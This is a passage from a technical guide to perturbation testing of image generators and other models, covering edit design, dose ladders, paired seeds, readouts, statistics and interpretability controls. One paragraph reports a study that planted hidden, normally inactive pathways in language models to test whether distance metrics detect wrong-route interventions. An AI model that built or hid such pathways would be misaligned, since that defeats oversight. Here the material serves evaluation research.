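Filling a gap also adds content that depends on what the inpainter has learned. Suppose a tester removes a parked car from a street scene and the inpainter leaves a dark patch on the road. If the generator under test then draws a shadow there, the result depends on both models. The tester may not notice this if both models learned from similar photographs, since the fill will resemble what both were trained on. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, had to exclude classes that their inpainter,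 Stable Diffusion, could not draw. They also filled no more than half of each picture, because beyond that the inpainter often added another object. Repeating the test with a second, unrelated inpainter doubles the work but should expose many of these effects.

Another option is to edit the image without a second generator, by splitting it into components, changing one and recombining them. Zhao and colleagues did this to their gas maps with constrained diffusion decomposition, which separates structures by size.

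The components can also be learned. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) use a pretrained network to convert a picture to a code, then write the code as a sum of learned directions. They change the amount of one direction and turn the result back into a picture. This last step uses a diffusion model, so the method also has the problem of relying on a second model's assumptions.

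An edit can keep every component within its normal range and still produce an abnormal combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for edits to a network's activations, and the geometry is the same for images. If ordinary cases fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both ordinary. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre.

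Small edits are the cheapest way to stay close to the training data, though a single pure red pixel in a grey street is small and still very unusual. Gradual edits, which move one property through a series of steps, show where a response begins and whether it reverses. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, made such series in three ways:

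- They photographed toy animals on a turntable, which gives real pictures but takes work for every object.
- They blended coloured patches into pictures of skin lesions at increasing opacity.
- They had an image editor darken the fur of cats and dogs, turning up the strength with which it followed the instruction.

The fur series worked well on classifiers with a known flaw. Penzel and Denzler had trained two classifiers on pictures in which fur colour indicated the species, and a third on ordinary pictures. As dark cats became lighter, the flawed classifiers' outputs changed by an average of 0.0047 and 0.0031 per step, compared with 0.0015 for the ordinary one.

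They also describe a case that comparing two endpoints would miss. An age classifier might predict higher ages as brown hair turns grey, then lower ones when it becomes fully white, because some young people bleach their hair. In the editor-based series, equal steps in instruction strength may not produce equal steps in darkness, so it is better to measure the darkness of each edited picture and plot the response against that.

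### Why realistic edits change several things

In *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025), an editor that was supposed to give a man bangs also added traces of makeup and altered his identity. Bender and colleagues describe the same problem in a set of celebrity photographs, where blond hair tends to occur with being female and wearing heavy makeup.

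This happens because editors learn what pictures with a given attribute usually look like. If 80 of every 100 training pictures with bangs show women, making a man's face more feminine brings it closer to a typical picture with bangs, while changing only his hair produces a rarer picture. The tester therefore often has to give up some realism to change one thing at a time.

An editor that favours realism may not make the edit at all. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) tried adding beards to women, a rare combination in its training data. Its method changed a classifier's decision in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 74.8% for a baseline that forced the edit. The paper treats this as a strength. In a perturbation probe, however, a tester who didn't look at the edited pictures could conclude that beards have no effect on the model, when the editor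 had added hardly any.

Some edits should have side effects. Adding rain, for example, may make an umbrella appear. In a perturbation probe, the generator should produce these side effects, not the editing tool. If the tester lowers the sun in a conditioning image and the editing tool also lengthens the shadow, the input already shows the change that the generator was supposed to produce.

The tester should measure the target and the other main attributes in the edited input before running the generator. Bender and colleagues convert each edited picture back to a code and check that the intended component moved the right way. They tried this on a fireboat and lifeboat classifier that they had trained to rely on jets of water. When they calculated the effect from the code alone, one direction, which an automatic tool had labelled "hertfordshire", appeared to change the classifier's decision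 in 309 cases. Only 4 of these were confirmed when they generated and checked the pictures, compared with 92 of 444 for the water jet.

The check covers only the intended component, so it misses side effects. In another test, edits meant to add or remove railway tracks often rearranged the whole scene. If the tester can't remove a side effect, it helps to change the same target again with a different method. If a response appears both with an automatic editor and with recolouring by hand, it is less likely to be caused by either tool's side effects.

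### Choosing a dose ladder

If an edit is too weak, the model's response is lost in the noise, and if it is too strong, the input falls outside the range the model was trained on. The right strength also differs between pictures. Bender and colleagues first tried changing a component by a fixed multiple of its starting value. Multiples of 1 or less barely changed the faces, while multiples of 5 or more produced pictures unlike real faces. They now move the component to the highest or lowest value found in a set of validation images, so the size of the change adapts to each picture.

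A dose ladder applies the same edit at several strengths. For the 2 m post from earlier, the ladder can start with the sun at 45 degrees.

1. Find the usual range of the edited quantity in the training images, or in similar images if the training set is not public. Say that 98% of the pictures have the sun between 20 and 70 degrees. Percentiles are safer than the minimum and maximum, which a single mislabelled picture can set.
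2. Measure the noise floor with null edits. Here it is 0.1 m of shadow.
3. Find the smallest edit whose expected response is clearly above the noise floor. Three times the floor is a reasonable start. Lowering the sun by one degree adds only 0.07 m, but lowering it by five adds 0.38 m.
4. Space the steps between that edit and the edge of the range. Angles of 45, 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20 degrees give expected shadows of 2.00, 2.38, 2.86, 3.46, 4.29 and 5.49 m. For a scaled edit, equal ratios between steps usually make more sense than equal differences.
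5. Try the ladder on a few pictures that will not be in the main test, inspect the edited inputs, and then fix the strengths. Steps outside the range, such as 10 degrees, should be marked as extrapolation before any results come in.

Sometimes the smallest measurable edit is already outside the training range. Averaging over more seeds can make smaller edits measurable. If the runs are independent, using four times as many seeds halves the random error. If that isn't enough, the tester needs another edit or a more sensitive readout.

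### Checking the edited inputs

Simple statistics catch many bad edits. The tester can measure brightness, edge sharpness and fine detail in each edited input and compare them with the same measurements on training images. If only 3 in 1,000 training images have an edge as sharp as the dot's outline, the outline needs softening.

Distances between whole images need a baseline, because real images also differ from one another. Grant and colleagues compare their altered activations with natural ones, and natural ones with each other. A tester can do the same with images by splitting the real ones in half and measuring how far each image in one half is from its nearest neighbour in the other. An edited image's distance from its nearest real neighbour should fall within the usual range of these distances.

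Passing such a check does not make the test fair, as Liu and Chen (2026) found with language models in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all their ordinary prompts but could activate when someone altered the model's activations, so they knew exactly which alterations gave the expected answer by the wrong route. They then tested whether distance from natural activations could identify these alterations, on a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two common distance measures never scored above 0.62. On a pronoun-choice task they scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the wrong-route cases tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

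The numbers may differ for image edits, but the difficulty is the same because a distance measures how unusual an input is, not whether the unusual part affects the output.

### When the test needs an unfamiliar input

Within the training range, a model that only imitates its training pictures can appear to have learned a rule. With the sun at 10 degrees, outside that range, the shadow formula gives a length of 11.3 m, while copying a training picture with the sun at 20 degrees gives 5.5 m. Grant and colleagues point out that whether an unnatural state does harm depends on the claim under test, and that it can even be desirable. Testing whether a model has learned a general rule requires some inputs that the training data did not cover.

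New combinations of familiar values are often the fairest choice. If the training pictures include 4 m posts and the sun at 25 degrees, but never both together, each value is familiar but the model has no matching picture to copy. The formula gives a shadow length of 8.6 m for this combination.

A test with unfamiliar inputs requires stronger evidence than a test within the range. The size of the responses should match the rule's predictions at several steps, and the rule and copying must predict clearly different results at those steps. The responses should also continue smoothly from those inside the range. Agreement between separately trained copies of the model is valuable where copies exist, because Hase and colleagues' argument implies that responses to unfamiliar inputs can depend on the training seed. An equally strange edit that should have no effect must also leave the shadow unchanged.

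Failure is harder to interpret. A 7 m shadow at 10 degrees matches neither prediction, and the model may still follow the formula between 20 and 70 degrees. Shadows that stay at 5.5 m for every angle below 20 degrees, however, would be evidence of copying.

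## Running matched generations and measuring the difference

Once the tester has fixed the expected response and the strengths of the edit, the probe takes five steps.

1. Fix everything except the edit: the noise, the sampler and its number of steps, the picture size and every other input.
2. Generate one picture without the edit and one with it.
3. Confirm that the edit took place. For an edited image or map, check the input. For an edited prompt, check the output too, because the model may have ignored the prompt.
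4. Repeat with new seeds and new starting images, and run some null edits alongside.
5. Subtract within each pair, then report the average difference and its uncertainty.

Pairs that fail the check in step 3 should stay in the count. Dropping them would make a model that ignores half of its prompts and draws perfect shadows for the rest look as good as one that draws perfect shadows every time.

### Why shared noise helps

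Shadow lengths differ between seeds for reasons unrelated to the sun, such as how tall the model draws the post. Let A be the length without the edit and B the length with it, and suppose that both vary across seeds with standard deviation s. If r is the correlation between A and B at the same seed, then

$$\text{Var}(B - A) = s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2s^2(1 - r)$$

Averaging over n pairs divides this variance by n. With s = 1, an effect of 0.1 equals two standard errors when n = 800(1 − r). That is 800 pairs when r = 0, as with independent seeds, and 40 when r = 0.95. With that many pairs, the test detects the effect only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below 0.1 as above it. Doubling the number of pairs raises this to about 80%.

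In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) ran a simulated economy with and without a basic income on 22 shared seeds and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between paired outcomes. In one setting, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, but −0.097 to 0.018 when Sharma treated the same 44 runs as independent.

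Pairing increases the number of generations needed when r is negative. The sign-flipping sampler described earlier has r = −1, so detecting an effect of 0.1 would take 1,600 pairs, twice as many as with independent seeds.

In image models, r depends on the edit and on what the tester measures. *Naïve PAINE* (2026) found very little correlation between preference scores for the same noise under different prompts. Changing one word should usually leave more in common than changing the whole prompt, but it is better to estimate r from a small pilot than to assume it. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) compared changing the seed with changing a style word on 1,000 prompts. The new seed altered the picture more on all three measures, so the effect of the word would be hard to see with unmatched seeds.

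### When the same seed gives different noise

A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but not what the program uses each number for. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes how this spoils comparisons in epidemic models. Suppose a run with vaccination makes one extra random draw per vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine works. Every later event then gets a different number than it did in the run without vaccination, even if the vaccine is a placebo.

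Some image pipelines draw random numbers while encoding the conditioning image, as did three of the five editors benchmarked in *Déjà-VAE* (Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2026). Adding a second conditioning image to such a pipeline would shift all the later draws. The simplest fix is to draw the noise once, save it and pass the same arrays to both runs.

Some systems also rewrite the prompt before generating an image. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) resampled three open-weight systems, and each produced a new random rewriting for every image. Two rewritings can differ in much more than the edited word, so the tester should save one rewritten prompt and edit that. Most commercial text-to-image models don't let users set the seed, according to *AtelierEval* (2026). For those models r is 0, and the tester needs the larger number of runs.

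Models that draw tokens one at a time need shared noise for every token. A common sampler adds a random number to the log-probability of each candidate token and picks the token with the highest total. If both runs use the same random numbers, they pick the same token unless the edit has changed the probabilities enough to give a different token the highest total. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, compared language models this way and needed up to 75% fewer samples, which corresponds to r = 0.75 in the formula above. In an image, one changed token alters the context for all later ones, so an early difference can lead to more differences later.

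### What a single seed can hide

High correlation between paired pictures can also mean that the noise largely determines the result. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the image model FLUX.1-dev on pictures of counted objects, then combined 100 noise samples with 3,000 prompts for 1 to 50 objects. Each noise sample tended to produce particular counts, often despite the number in the prompt, and objects appeared in nearly the same places whatever the prompt. A tester who changed "30 rabbits" to "40 rabbits" at one seed might therefore see no change, even if the average count over many seeds rises.

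Sharing seeds doesn't bias that average. As Corvelo Benz and colleagues note, it changes only how outputs are paired, not how likely each output is. But a test with too few seeds can miss an effect. If an edit has an effect at 10% of seeds, a test with 10 seeds will show no effect 35% of the time, and a test with 30 seeds 4% of the time.

Selecting strong results and reporting them from the same seeds overstates the effect. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) selected prompts whose pictures leaned towards a stereotype, then remeasured 300 of the selected cases on three new seeds. The average lean fell from 1.73 to 1.20, so part of the original figure was due to chance.

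The number of seeds needed depends on the measurement. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) ran 1,000 seeds on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and repeatedly averaged smaller random subsets. It settled on 100 because adding more made little difference.

### What each readout misses

| Readout | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference | Subtracts one output from the other | Treats a tiny shift of the picture as a large change |
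| Ratio map | Divides one output by the other | Exaggerates changes where the denominator is small |
| Feature distance | Compares the outputs' features in a pretrained network | Can miss small objects and exact positions |
| Trained measuring tool | Estimates one property, such as depth, in both outputs | Adds its own errors and ignores all other properties |
| Divergence | Compares the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs | Needs access to those probabilities |

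Pixel differences are best for showing where a picture changed, but averaging them over the whole picture can hide a local response. If a 5 × 5 dot changes brightness by 0.5 in a 256 × 256 picture, the average change is only 0.0002. The tester should average over the region where the response should appear and report the rest of the picture separately. Pixel differences work badly when objects move slightly. Shifting a fence of thin black and white slats by the width of one slat changes nearly every pixel, though the fence looks the same.

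A ratio map suits expectations such as "twice as bright", but it is unreliable in dark areas. If the edit adds 1 unit of brightness everywhere, a pixel at 100 rises to 101, a ratio of 1.01, while a pixel at 0.1 rises to 1.1, a ratio of 11. Noise alone can move a dark pixel from 0.05 to 0.15, a ratio of 3. The tester can leave out pixels below a brightness fixed in advance, or add a constant to both outputs before dividing. Adding 10 reduces the ratio of 11 to 1.10 and leaves the other at about 1.01. Subtracting maps of log brightness is also unreliable in dark areas, because a difference of logs is the log of a ratio.

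Feature distances such as LPIPS are less sensitive to tiny shifts, but the result depends on the network that supplies the features. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, may miss fine spatial detail and small objects, according to *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026). It is therefore a poor choice for finding a painted dot. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested three distances on textures, where two crops of the same original should be closer than an original and an imitation. DreamSim ranked these pairs correctly most consistently, ahead of LPIPS and DISTS. But image changes designed to distort DreamSim and LPIPS scores can do so, as *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes, so a large distance doesn't guarantee a visible change.

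Divergence can detect a response that the finished picture doesn't show. Suppose a video predictor gives a 1% chance that a patch contains the red dot, and the edit raises this to 40%. The most likely patch is still plain, so a picture built from the most likely patches doesn't change, but the divergence is 0.4 ln(0.40/0.01) + 0.6 ln(0.60/0.99), or about 1.18, compared with 0 for no change. This makes divergence useful for following a mark through a video model. Its size doesn't show what changed, so the tester still has to look at which outcomes became more likely.

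### The noise floor, compression and inversion

To find the noise floor, the tester can first run the unedited input twice with the same noise. The outputs should be identical or differ only slightly, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. The tester can then run a null edit through the whole pipeline, for example by opening, rescaling and saving the conditioning image without altering its contents.

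The change caused by a new seed provides a second baseline. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) varied the number of objects requested from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Within the range the model could follow, changing the requested number moved the count in the image about twice as far as changing the seed did. Beyond that range, it moved the count only about as far as a new seed did, and not towards the requested number.

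Compression adds error whenever a model works on latent images. Libman and colleagues repeatedly encoded and decoded 179 images without editing them, and measured the damage by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where higher is better. A PSNR of 30 dB means a typical error of about 3% of the brightness range, and 20 dB means 10%. After five cycles, the PSNR was 29.9 dB for FLUX.2 and 22.1 dB for Stable Diffusion 1.5. After 25 cycles, it had fallen to 15.0 dB and 9.6 dB, respectively. *REED-VAE* (2025) reports that plain cycles and repeated editing build up similar artefacts, so artefacts from one are easy to mistake for artefacts from the other.

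Image editors introduce unrequested changes. When Libman and colleagues told FLUX.2 [klein] ten times in a row to keep an image unchanged, the result had an average LPIPS distance of 0.41 from the original. Passing the latent image directly from one turn to the next, which avoids repeated compression, only reduced the distance to 0.34.

Inversion, which runs a diffusion model backwards from a picture to noise, is also inexact. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Matters*, inverted images with FLUX.1-dev and regenerated them from the same prompt. With four different numerical methods, the PSNR ranged from 16.6 to 22.8 dB. For the simplest method, they prove that

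$$\text{error} \le \frac{2C}{L}\left(e^{LT} - 1\right)h$$

where h is the largest step, T is the length of the path, C measures how much the path curves, and L measures how sharply the model's direction of travel can differ between nearby images. Halving the steps halves this bound. Raising L from 1 to 3 makes it 3.7 times as large when T = 1 and C stays the same.

More detailed prompts lowered L in their measurements and raised the PSNR to between 18.2 and 24.5 dB. This could mislead a tester whose edit adds detail to the prompt, because better inversion alone might change the picture. The tester should invert the photograph once, with the original prompt, and start both generations from the resulting noise.

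For the same reason, the comparison should be between two generated outputs. Suppose compression darkens the grass by 6 grey levels and the edit darkens it by another 10. The edited output is 16 levels darker than the original photograph but 10 levels darker than the unedited output, and 10 is the correct measure of the response to the edit. The compression errors cancel less well where the edit changes what the decoder has to reconstruct.

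### CPathOGen in practice

Singhal and Rai built their tissue generator, CPathOGen, to make matched pairs for testing other models. Its two main inputs are a map of where each type of cell should go and a list of 16 numbers describing the nuclei and the colour of the stain. Singhal and Rai ran CellViT++, HoVer-Net and StarDist on images generated from 1,000 starting conditions to check whether the images matched these inputs.

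| Check | CellViT++ | HoVer-Net | StarDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells, requested and measured (rank correlation) | 0.952 | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Cells within 25 pixels of the requested place (F1) | 0.726 | 0.625 | 0.798 |
| Size of nuclei, across images (rank correlation) | 0.941 | 0.896 | 0.935 |
| Solidity of nuclei, across images | 0.649 | 0.499 | 0.570 |
| Size of nuclei, same image at five strengths (median) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
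| Solidity of nuclei, same image at five strengths (median) | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.500 |

Solidity is lower when a nucleus has dents in its outline. StarDist's position score can't be compared with the other two because those also required the right cell type. As a control, Singhal and Rai paired each map with a real image from another patient. The correlation for cell number dropped to −0.031 and the position score to 0.134, so the high scores depend on the requested map and not just on realistic tissue.

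The generator clearly controls the number of cells and the size of nuclei. Its control of solidity is less certain, because StarDist measured a much weaker response than the other two programs did. A median of 1.000 means that at least half of the images had all five strengths in the right order.

For each map, Singhal and Rai generated eight candidate images with different seeds and kept only the one that matched the map best. This is reasonable when the images are used to test another model. In a test of the generator itself, this selection would hide the seeds at which the generator did not follow the map, so the tester should report all eight results.

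They then gave the matched images to models that predict breast cancer subtype. Enlarging the nuclei changed the prediction of the most accurate model, UNI2-h, in 36% of cases. Changing the brightness of the stain did the same in 35% of cases and rotating the image in 15%, though neither should affect the subtype. The 36% figure is therefore not enough to conclude that the model responds strongly to biology.

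### Uncertainty over seeds, images and places

Responses vary between images and between seeds for the same image. With m images and k fresh seeds for each, the variance of the average response is

$$\frac{s_{\text{image}}^2}{m} + \frac{s_{\text{seed}}^2}{mk}$$

Suppose the measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 between images and 0.5 between seeds. With 100 pairs, testing 100 images with one seed each gives a standard error of 0.058, while testing 10 images with 10 seeds each gives 0.107. Using more images is therefore usually the better way to estimate a general effect, but only more seeds on the same image will make an estimate for that image more precise.

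The formula assumes new seeds for every image. If all 100 images share one seed, the result may depend on something peculiar to that seed, and resampling the images can't reveal it.

Resampling, or bootstrapping, estimates the uncertainty from the data. The tester draws a new set of images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, keeps all the pairs that belong to each image, and calculates the average. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives a confidence interval. Related images should be resampled together. Singhal and Rai resampled whole patients, and *Same Layout, Different Count* resampled whole types of object. In the smaller pictures from the second study, when the prompt requested between 12 and 30 objects, the type of object explained 71% of the variance in the logarithm of the count and the requested number explained 0.4%. Treating pictures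 of the same type of object as independent would have made the results look much more certain than they were.

Searching a whole difference map for a response requires a stricter threshold. A 32 × 32 grid has 1,024 cells, and about 47 will exceed two standard errors by chance even if the edit did nothing. Dividing the usual 5% error rate by the number of cells raises the threshold to about 4.1 standard errors. This is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring cells tend to change together.

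A less wasteful method assumes that, if the edit had no effect, each pair's difference map would be just as likely to have its signs reversed. The tester reverses the signs of a random selection of maps, averages all the maps and records the largest value in any cell of the average. After repeating this 1,000 times, the tester counts a cell in the real average as a response if it exceeds 95% of the recorded values. A tester who wrote down column 52 beforehand can test that column at the ordinary threshold and use the stricter one for the rest of the map.

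## Controls that separate learned structure from effects of the probe

A response can exceed the noise floor and appear in the expected place without coming from learned structure. A faulty test can also fail to produce a response that the model should show. A control is useful when learned structure and the rival explanation would lead to different results.

### When the output copies the input

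Suppose a model turns coarse rainfall maps into detailed ones. The tester multiplies the rain in a coarse map by 1.2, and the total in the detailed map rises by 20%, as expected. But stretching the coarse map to the detailed map's size, which involves no learning, also raises the total by 20%.

To catch this, the tester can run the same edit through a copy baseline, such as resizing the input or repeating the last video frame. A linear baseline is a little stronger. The tester fits a weighted sum that predicts each output pixel from the input pixels around it, then measures how that formula responds to the edit. The model should come closer to the expected response than the baseline does:

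$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{model's error}}{\text{baseline's error}}$$

If the baseline misses the expected rainfall by 4 mm and the model misses it by 1 mm, the skill is 0.75. In the scaling test the baseline's error is zero, so no model can beat it and the tester needs another edit. Moving the rain towards a mountain range would be better if a weather simulation predicts that much more of it should then fall on the slopes facing the wind. The stretched map would miss that increase because it only moves the rain.

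Some of an edit's apparent success can also predate the edit. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) describes an experiment that altered activations in Stable Diffusion to move the main object in a picture by about 100 pixels in each direction. The object's new outline matched the target outline with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, where 1 is perfect overlap and 0 is none. The unedited pictures already scored 0.46, because a large object overlaps its shifted outline, so the effect of the edit is the rise from 0.46 to 0.69.

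Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the object's outline was readable in the latent image itself. After 5 of 15 denoising steps, a linear classifier on the denoiser's activations found the main object with a Dice coefficient of 0.84. A similar classifier on the autoencoder that Stable Diffusion uses to compress pictures scored 0.15. By the last step, the scores were 0.85 and 0.71. The early result is good evidence that the denoiser computes where the object is. The late result is much weaker evidence, since by then most of the outline can be read from the latent image.

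### When an untrained network responds in the same way

A network's architecture can produce a plausible response before any training. In a simple convolutional network, each layer combines a pixel with its eight neighbours, so after five layers an edit to one pixel can affect at most an 11 × 11 square. A network with random weights will therefore also pass a test that checks only whether a local edit has a local effect.

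Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the untrained-network control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) to test saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influenced a classifier's decision. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output, and recalculated the maps at each stage. Maps based on plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that gives crisp images, hardly changed even after all the learned weights had been replaced. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

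In a second control, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in a picture of a 0, although these networks had learned no real connection between digits and labels.

For a generator, a model trained on shuffled labels is often a better control than an untrained one. An untrained diffusion model produces noise, so there is no shadow to measure. If the tester shuffles the sun angles among the training pictures, the model should still learn to draw realistic posts and shadows, but the angle it receives will contain no information about the shadow. If its shadows still seem to lengthen as the requested sun sinks, something is wrong with the probe. This control requires a full training run, so it is practical only for fairly small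 models.

The tester should compare the sizes of the responses in the trained and randomised networks, not just check whether each exceeds chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of a brain scan linked activity in a dead salmon to human emotions. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes that kind of error. The paper argues that the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network. It also suggests less drastic comparison models, such as a partly trained copy, or a copy with a single block randomised to test whether the response depends on what that block learned.

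### Where the untrained-network control goes wrong

A trained and an untrained network can give similar responses even when the probe works. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so even a correct saliency map may resemble one from a random network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks without this problem. In one, each picture could contain both a digit and an added shape, and they trained one model to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test, but here it highlighted the correct object for each model and produced maps that clearly differed from those of a random network. A tester should therefore compare the networks on a case where learning ought to make a visible difference.

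The opposite mistake is to count any difference between the trained and untrained models as a success. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that a saliency method that returns pure noise does very well on the control, because two unrelated noise maps have almost nothing in common. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights can itself make a method's output noisier. In a perturbation probe, the untrained model will nearly always respond differently from the trained one in some way, so the test is whether the trained model gives the expected response and the untrained one does not.

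Randomising can also leave much of a model intact. When Binder and colleagues randomised individual layers of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes often stayed correlated with the original ones, because the network has connections that carry information around each layer. Testing whether the randomised model can still do its ordinary task is a useful check.

The choice of random weights also matters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into simpler parts, to language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored how well a short description of each part predicted when it was active, and the scores were often similar for trained and random networks. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones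 gave results closer to the trained model's than the model's own starting weights did, so matched weights are the stricter control. The trained and random networks did differ in what their parts responded to. In the random networks, the parts tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, even in later layers.

Finally, the trained and random models may have different baselines. In *SAEBench* (2025), a random model scored higher than the trained one on a measure based on how perturbations affect trained classifiers. The comparison is misleading because the classifiers were much less accurate on the random model before any perturbation. Reporting the baseline without perturbation next to each response makes such cases easy to spot.

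### When any disturbance has the same effect

Some models change their output whenever anything in the input changes. Singhal and Rai's subtype classifier, for example, changed its output about as often for brighter stain as for larger nuclei. A placebo edit tests for this. It should match the real edit in size, location and how unusual it makes the input, but leave the property being tested unchanged.

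If the real edit moves a lamp, the placebo can move a vase of similar size and brightness by the same distance. If the real edit changes "noon" to "sunset" in the prompt, the placebo can change "noon" to "midday". Kneifl and colleagues pushed a video model's activations both rightward and leftward, and the leftward push served as a placebo for the rightward one.

Two edits matched pixel by pixel may still disturb the model unequally, so using several placebo edits is safer. Suppose moving the lamp darkens the place where the new shadow should fall by 14 grey levels, while 19 placebos darken it by 1 to 5. If the lamp edit were no different from the placebos, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing the most darkening, so the result is significant at the usual 5% level. If the placebos ranged from 2 to 16 instead, a darkening of 14 would be little evidence that the model had learned where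 the shadow belongs.

The comparison should use the readout for the expected response, not the total change in the picture. Moving a vase can alter as many pixels as moving a lamp, and a good model will redraw the vase and its shadow. But moving the vase shouldn't darken the part of the wall where moving the lamp would have cast a new shadow.

### When the probe supplies the answer

Subtracting two outputs involves no training, but some probes contain a trained part that may learn the answer by itself. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, tested whether image generators contain maps of surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face. They added small adapters to Stable Diffusion, equal to 0.17% of its parameters, and trained them on 4,000 labelled pictures. The adapted network estimated surface directions in real photographs with an average error of 20.3 degrees,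 but the adapters may have learned to do this from scratch.

Du and colleagues trained the same adapters on a randomly initialised copy of the network and got poor results, so the adapters alone can't account for the results from the trained network. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on their linear classifiers, which located the main object with a Dice coefficient of 0.85 in the trained Stable Diffusion but at most 0.30 in a randomised version.

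Du and colleagues also tried adapters on DINOv2, a vision network that doesn't generate images, and the average error was 19.7 degrees. Good general-purpose features plus a small trained addition may therefore be enough, so the results don't establish that the generator had already computed the surface directions. Later versions of Stable Diffusion gave better maps than earlier ones, which fits the idea that generators learn about surfaces as they improve, but the later versions could also have better general features. Testing the adapter on a random network rules out the adapter as the whole explanation, but doesn't rule out general-purpose features.

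### Completeness and selectivity

An edit can also mislead if it only partly changes its target, which can hide a real response, or if it changes other properties too, which can produce a false one. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines scores for these two faults, using the language model BERT.

Canby and colleagues had BERT fill in the verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with the subject, "boy", and not with "keys". They altered BERT's activations to change whether the subject was encoded as singular or plural. They then used separate classifiers on the altered activations to check whether the subject's number had changed, as it should, and whether the other noun's number had stayed the same.

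Let p be the classifier's probabilities for the target property and q its probabilities for the other one. The distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences, written TV. Then

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \text{TV}(p_{\text{after}},\, p_{\text{goal}})$$

$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{TV}(q_{\text{after}},\, q_{\text{before}})}{m}$$

where m is the largest change that was possible from q_before. Their harmonic mean is the reliability, 2CS/(C + S), where C is completeness and S is selectivity. Doing nothing gives perfect selectivity but little completeness, and the harmonic mean penalises that heavily.

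The scores below are for BERT's last layer, with each method at its best strength. "Swap" methods change singular to plural or the reverse, and "removal" methods try to erase the property.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Nonlinear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
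| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits changed the target more thoroughly, but beyond some point they damaged the other property, and reliability levelled off or fell. Nonlinear swaps did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. The size of the trade-off isn't fixed, though. A newer method in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reached perfect completeness on two other language models, with higher reliability than the older methods in nearly all tests.

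AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so their results differ because AlterRep changes the property's value while INLP removes the property. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a real sentence, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. Canby and colleagues think this is why removal performs so badly. By the same reasoning, moving a lamp in an image should be a better test than covering it with a grey patch, which is unlike the images the model was trained on.

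Completeness and selectivity can both be calculated for edited images. Suppose an edit is meant to put a lamp on the right, and a classifier then gives a 90% probability that it is there. The completeness is 0.90. If the probability that the scene is indoors falls from 80% to 60%, it has changed by 0.20 out of a possible 0.80, so the selectivity is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75. The reliability is then 0.82. Calculating both scores at each step of a dose ladder shows where the edit starts to cause damage.

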